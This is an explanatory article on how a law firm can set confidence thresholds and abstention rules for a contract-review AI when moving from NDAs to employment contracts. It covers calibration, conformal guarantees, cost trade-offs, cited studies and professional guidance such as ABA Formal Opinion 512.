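Even a system adapted to employment contracts will get some answers wrong, so the firm has to decide which answers it can use without a lawyer reading the clause. *Abstention* means passing an item to a person instead of answering it. The system usually abstains when its confidence is below a set threshold. The share of items it answers is its *coverage*. Raising the threshold usually lowers the error rate among the answers it gives, but it also lowers coverage and leaves lawyers more to read.

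### One threshold on two document types

Suppose the firm runs its system on 1,000 clauses from NDAs and 1,000 from employment contracts, all with known answers:

| System's confidence | NDA clauses | Wrong answers | Employment clauses | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95–100% | 500 | 5 | 300 | 9 |
| 90–94% | 200 | 9 | 200 | 25 |
| 80–89% | 100 | 10 | 200 | 50 |
| Below 80% | 200 | 60 | 300 | 120 |

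The firm used the NDAs to choose a threshold of 80%. At that threshold, the system releases 800 of the NDA answers, of which 24 (3%) are wrong, and 700 of the employment answers, of which 84 (12%) are wrong. Without the known answers to check against, the firm would see only that coverage had fallen from 80% to 70%, which looks like sensible caution.

*Calibration* is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. When this system reports 80–89% confidence, it is right on 90% of the NDA clauses but only 75% of the employment clauses, so it is slightly underconfident on NDAs and overconfident on employment contracts. The firm can still use a poorly calibrated model by raising the threshold, as long as wrong answers tend to get lower scores than right ones. If wrong answers score as high as right ones, no threshold will separate them.

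### Resetting the threshold

The firm can reset the threshold using a random sample of employment contracts that its lawyers have labelled:

1. Run the system on these contracts and record its confidence in each answer.
2. For each possible threshold, count the released answers and the errors among them.
3. Choose the lowest threshold with an acceptable error rate, then check it on contracts that played no part in the choice.

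The last step matters even within one collection of contracts: Tekin's cutoffs missed their 90% recall target on CUAD's test contracts.

If a lawyer takes six minutes per clause, the employment results give these choices:

| Threshold | Answers released | Wrong answers released | Clauses for lawyers | Lawyers' hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 700 | 84 (12%) | 300 | 30 |
| 90% | 500 | 34 (6.8%) | 500 | 50 |
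| 95% | 300 | 9 (3%) | 700 | 70 |

Returning to a 3% error rate requires a threshold of 95% and 40 more hours of reading per 1,000 clauses. With the first 20 of those hours, the model withholds 50 wrong answers, or one for every 24 minutes of reading. With the next 20, it withholds only 25 more, or one for every 48 minutes.

Whether the extra reading is worthwhile depends on the cost of a wrong answer. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, a study of US case law, treats a wrong answer that gets through as *k* times as bad as an unnecessary review:

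cost = k × wrong answers released + right answers sent to a lawyer

The three thresholds send 180, 330 and 505 right answers to lawyers. If *k* is 5, the weighted totals are 600, 500 and 550, so the 90% threshold is best. If *k* is 10, they are 1,020, 670 and 595, and 95% is best. Demir knows of no empirical estimate of *k* for legal research. The firm has to choose its own, which should be higher for a year's severance pay than for governing law. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) automates a similar search by trying 99 thresholds on labelled questions and penalising both unnecessary abstentions and errors that get through.

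The reliability of the new threshold depends on the sample used to set it. Nine errors in 300 released answers give a 95% interval of 1.6% to 5.6% for the error rate. If the firm had labelled 300 clauses instead of 1,000, it might have seen three errors in 90 released answers, with an interval of 1.1% to 9.3%. These intervals assume that each clause comes from a different contract.

If two lawyers each label the same 1,000 clauses at six minutes per clause, the labelling takes 200 hours in total. The 95% threshold saves 30 hours per 1,000 clauses compared with reading everything, so the firm recovers its labelling time after about 6,700 clauses. A firm that handles a few dozen employment contracts a year may do better to have a lawyer read them all.

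### Confidence on unfamiliar questions

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) fine-tuned a version of BERT on questions about encyclopaedia articles, then tested it on an even mix of such questions and questions from another collection, such as trivia or news. When the model's confidence was 60%, it was right about 80% of the time on familiar questions but 45% of the time on unfamiliar ones. It could answer only 48% of the mixed questions while keeping its accuracy at 80%.

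The researchers then trained a small second model to predict whether each answer was right. It used the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the first model's five highest probabilities. Its training data included questions from a third collection, separate from the two in the test. Coverage rose to 56% at the same accuracy, but a perfect ranking of right and wrong answers would have allowed 75%.

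Plain confidence did about as well as the second model when all the test questions came from one collection, but worse when a single threshold covered the mix. This suggests that a firm should set a separate threshold for each document type. When Kamath and colleagues had questions from the target collection, further training on them and then using plain confidence worked better than the second model.

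### Confidence in current models

The most direct evidence on contracts is discouraging. Baratov and colleagues tested whether ten open models gave correct labels on ContractNLI a higher probability than incorrect ones. Only the two smallest Gemma models passed consistently for all three labels. The most accurate model, Gemma-4 26B, passed for none. Eight of the ten failed on contradicted statements, though these are the rarest, so a real difference was harder to detect. The models also wrote an explanation before each label, and a model may give the label that matches its explanation a high probability whether or not the explanation is sound.

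Asking several times doesn't solve the problem, because models can repeat the same wrong answer on every call, as Zhang and colleagues found.

Demir tested what models do when the right answer isn't available. Each of 5,314 items contained an extract from a US court opinion and five possible holdings of the case it cited. In 1,670 items, the correct holding was replaced with a similar one from another case, so the right choice was a sixth option, "none". Six general language models still chose a holding in 38% to 86% of those items. Jev, which returns a probability for each option instead of text, did so in 30%, but it also chose "none" in 26% of the items where the correct holding was present.

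When Demir accepted an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash only if a second model, pplx-decider, agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of items, but unnecessary reviews rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Lawyers would review more than 12.7% of items, because that figure excludes reviews of items with no correct holding.

Demir's results also show why good calibration isn't enough. Two fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had almost the same calibration error (0.025 and 0.023, where 0 is perfect). A firm that compared only calibration would have missed that the second was better at separating items with a correct holding from items without one (AUROC of 0.889, against 0.777 for the first).

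Results outside law are also mixed. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026), on extracting fields from business documents, reports that word probabilities, stated confidence and agreement across attempts each accepted nearly every answer at practical thresholds. A method that combined several signals, including disagreement between two readings of the document, reached 99.1% accuracy on its most confident answers, against about 73% overall. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), four reasoning models abstained more often on questions they had got wrong than on those they had got right, on all four datasets. However, the share of questions they abstained on ranged from 4% to 46%, so a firm would need to run its own test to plan its lawyers' workload.

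### Trained predictors in a new programming language

A firm could train a second model to spot wrong answers on NDAs and then use it on employment contracts. There is a warning about this from research on computer code, which is not legal evidence. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, had two open models write programs. They then trained predictors on the models' internal activity to identify which programs would pass their tests. These are the AUROC scores of one such predictor and of the model's plain confidence, averaged over moves between Python, C++ and Java:

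| Model | Signal | Same language | New language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Trained predictor | 0.878 | 0.790 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Plain confidence | 0.759 | 0.755 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Trained predictor | 0.859 | 0.693 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Plain confidence | 0.696 | 0.691 |

The predictor's lead over plain confidence shrank from 0.12 to 0.04 on Qwen and from 0.16 to almost nothing on gpt-oss. Other trained predictors kept a lead of about 0.05 on Qwen, but none had a clear lead on gpt-oss.

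Contract review is arguably closer to another test by Campos and colleagues, in which each model judged whether a program was correct and trained predictors estimated whether that judgment was right. The predictors still outperformed confidence when the language changed. But Qwen's predictors did no better than guessing when moved from programming puzzles to more practical tasks. Their AUROC fell to between 0.45 and 0.49, below the 0.55 for plain confidence.

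Kamath and colleagues' second model kept its advantage on unfamiliar questions, perhaps because it was trained on more than one dataset. A firm that trains such a model should therefore use several document types and compare its predictions with the main model's own confidence scores on labelled employment contracts.

### Conformal guarantees

*Conformal* methods set a threshold that comes with a mathematical guarantee. One version limits the chance that the system releases a wrong answer to the next clause. Let α be the highest chance the firm will accept, *n* the number of labelled clauses, and *W(t)* the number of them with a wrong answer at or above threshold *t*. The firm chooses the lowest threshold for which

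(W(t) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Suppose α is 2.5%. The 80% threshold lets through 24 wrong answers on the 1,000 NDA clauses. This threshold qualifies because (24 + 1) / (1,000 + 1) is just under 2.5%.

The guarantee assumes that the 1,000 old clauses and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new clause is then equally likely to be any of the 1,001, so its chance of getting a wrong released answer is the share of the 1,001 that get one. The firm doesn't know whether the new clause will get one, so the formula adds 1 to the count in case it does.

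This guarantee is weaker than it may sound. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that the chance of releasing a wrong answer differs from the error rate among released answers. In the NDA example, the system releases a wrong answer for 2.4% of all clauses, but 3% of its released answers are wrong. If it had released only 100 answers and 24 were wrong, the 2.5% guarantee would still hold. The guarantee is also an average over all the questions, so it doesn't limit errors on severance pay in particular.

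A new document type breaks the assumption that old and new clauses are interchangeable, because the old clauses are all from NDAs and the new one is from an employment contract. At the 80% threshold, the system releases wrong answers to 84 of the 1,000 employment clauses, or 8.4%, which is more than three times the promised limit.

Reweighting can correct for some shifts within NDAs. In the earlier example, contracts that mention a staff handbook had become more common, so each was given a weight of 3 and every other contract a weight of 0.78. If nine of the 24 released errors came from contracts that mention a handbook, the weighted total is 9 × 3 + 15 × 0.78, or about 39 per 1,000. That exceeds the 2.5% limit, so the firm has to raise the 80% threshold.

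Reweighting can't help with clauses that never occur in NDAs or with a change of meaning. The firm can avoid both problems by applying the formula to labelled employment contracts, since new employment contracts are much more likely to be exchangeable with old ones. With the 1,000 employment clauses, the formula selects the 95% threshold for a 2.5% limit. With fewer than 39 labelled clauses, it can't guarantee that limit even if the system makes no errors.

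### When the system reports no clause

A lawyer can often check an answer quickly by reading the passage the system quotes. But if the system reports that an employment contract has no non-compete clause, there is no passage to check, and the lawyer has to search the whole contract.

*Contract2Plan* (2026), a design for handling procurement contracts, sends an item to a person when it has no supporting passage, when exceptions conflict, or when it can't determine which version of a term applies. Rules like these are useful because they don't depend on the model's confidence. They would also cover the earlier example of the missing staff handbook. But about 70% of CUAD's test questions have no answer in the contract, so sending every missing clause to a lawyer would defeat much of the purpose of the system.

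Low confidence is also a poor sign that a clause is missing. Kamath and colleagues tried to identify unanswerable questions by setting a confidence threshold. Their second model scored 54.0%, little better than the 48.9% they would have got by giving every question the more common verdict. Tekin's system answered 45.4% of the questions that had no answer. It also missed every source-code escrow passage because the contracts used to set its cutoffs contained none.

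The firm can sort clauses by how much it would cost to miss one. If the system finds no severance promise, a lawyer might read the whole contract. For clauses that would cost less to miss, the lawyer can check a random sample of the system's "no such clause" reports against the full contracts. If 200 checks find no missed clause, the true rate of missed clauses among these reports is probably below 1.5%.

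### How well lawyers catch errors

The calculations so far assume that lawyers correct every wrong answer they read. No published experiment appears to have measured how often lawyers catch a contract-review model's mistakes.

Unchecked AI errors do reach the courts. Demir cites a public tracker that listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations by October 2026. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for a point it didn't support. These counts can't be used to work out what share of errors lawyers catch, because nobody knows how many errors lawyers corrected before filing or how many the courts missed. Some of the people sanctioned for such filings also had no lawyer to check them.

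Suppose lawyers catch 90% of the wrong answers they read. At the 95% threshold, they read 195 wrong answers per 1,000 employment clauses and miss about 20. The system releases another nine unread, so about 29 wrong answers reach the client. At the 80% threshold, the total is 96. The higher threshold is still much better, but lawyers have read and missed about two-thirds of the errors that remain under it.

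A firm can measure how often its lawyers catch the model's errors by planting known wrong answers in their review queue and removing them before they reach a client. About 60 planted errors would give a rough estimate. They should include false reports that a clause is missing, since these are probably the easiest to overlook.

### What professional guidance requires

In the United States, the main guidance is Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association's ethics committee issued in July 2024. Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework* notes that the opinion isn't binding on lawyers. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. In one of its examples, a lawyer who uses a tool to summarise many long contracts doesn't necessarily have to read them all if earlier tests on a smaller set, checked by hand, showed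 that the tool was accurate.

This example supports releasing some answers unread, but the test has to be relevant to the contracts under review. A lawyer who had tested the system on NDAs would expect 3% of the released answers to be wrong, but on employment contracts 12% were wrong.

The opinion also allows a lawyer's past experience with a tool to justify less checking. An article in the National Law Review calls this inconsistent with the opinion's own description of these tools as "a rapidly moving target". Past experience is an equally weak guide when the tool stays the same but the document type changes.

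Newer proposals mostly concern court filings. According to Demir, the State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. Public comment closed in August 2026, and the rule was not yet in force that October. In June 2026 the Supreme Court of Texas gave preliminary approval to a rule under which anyone who signs a filing represents that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. These proposals don't specify how many contract clauses a lawyer must read, so a firm that releases a model's answers without a lawyer reading them should keep its test results and the reasons for its threshold for each document type.
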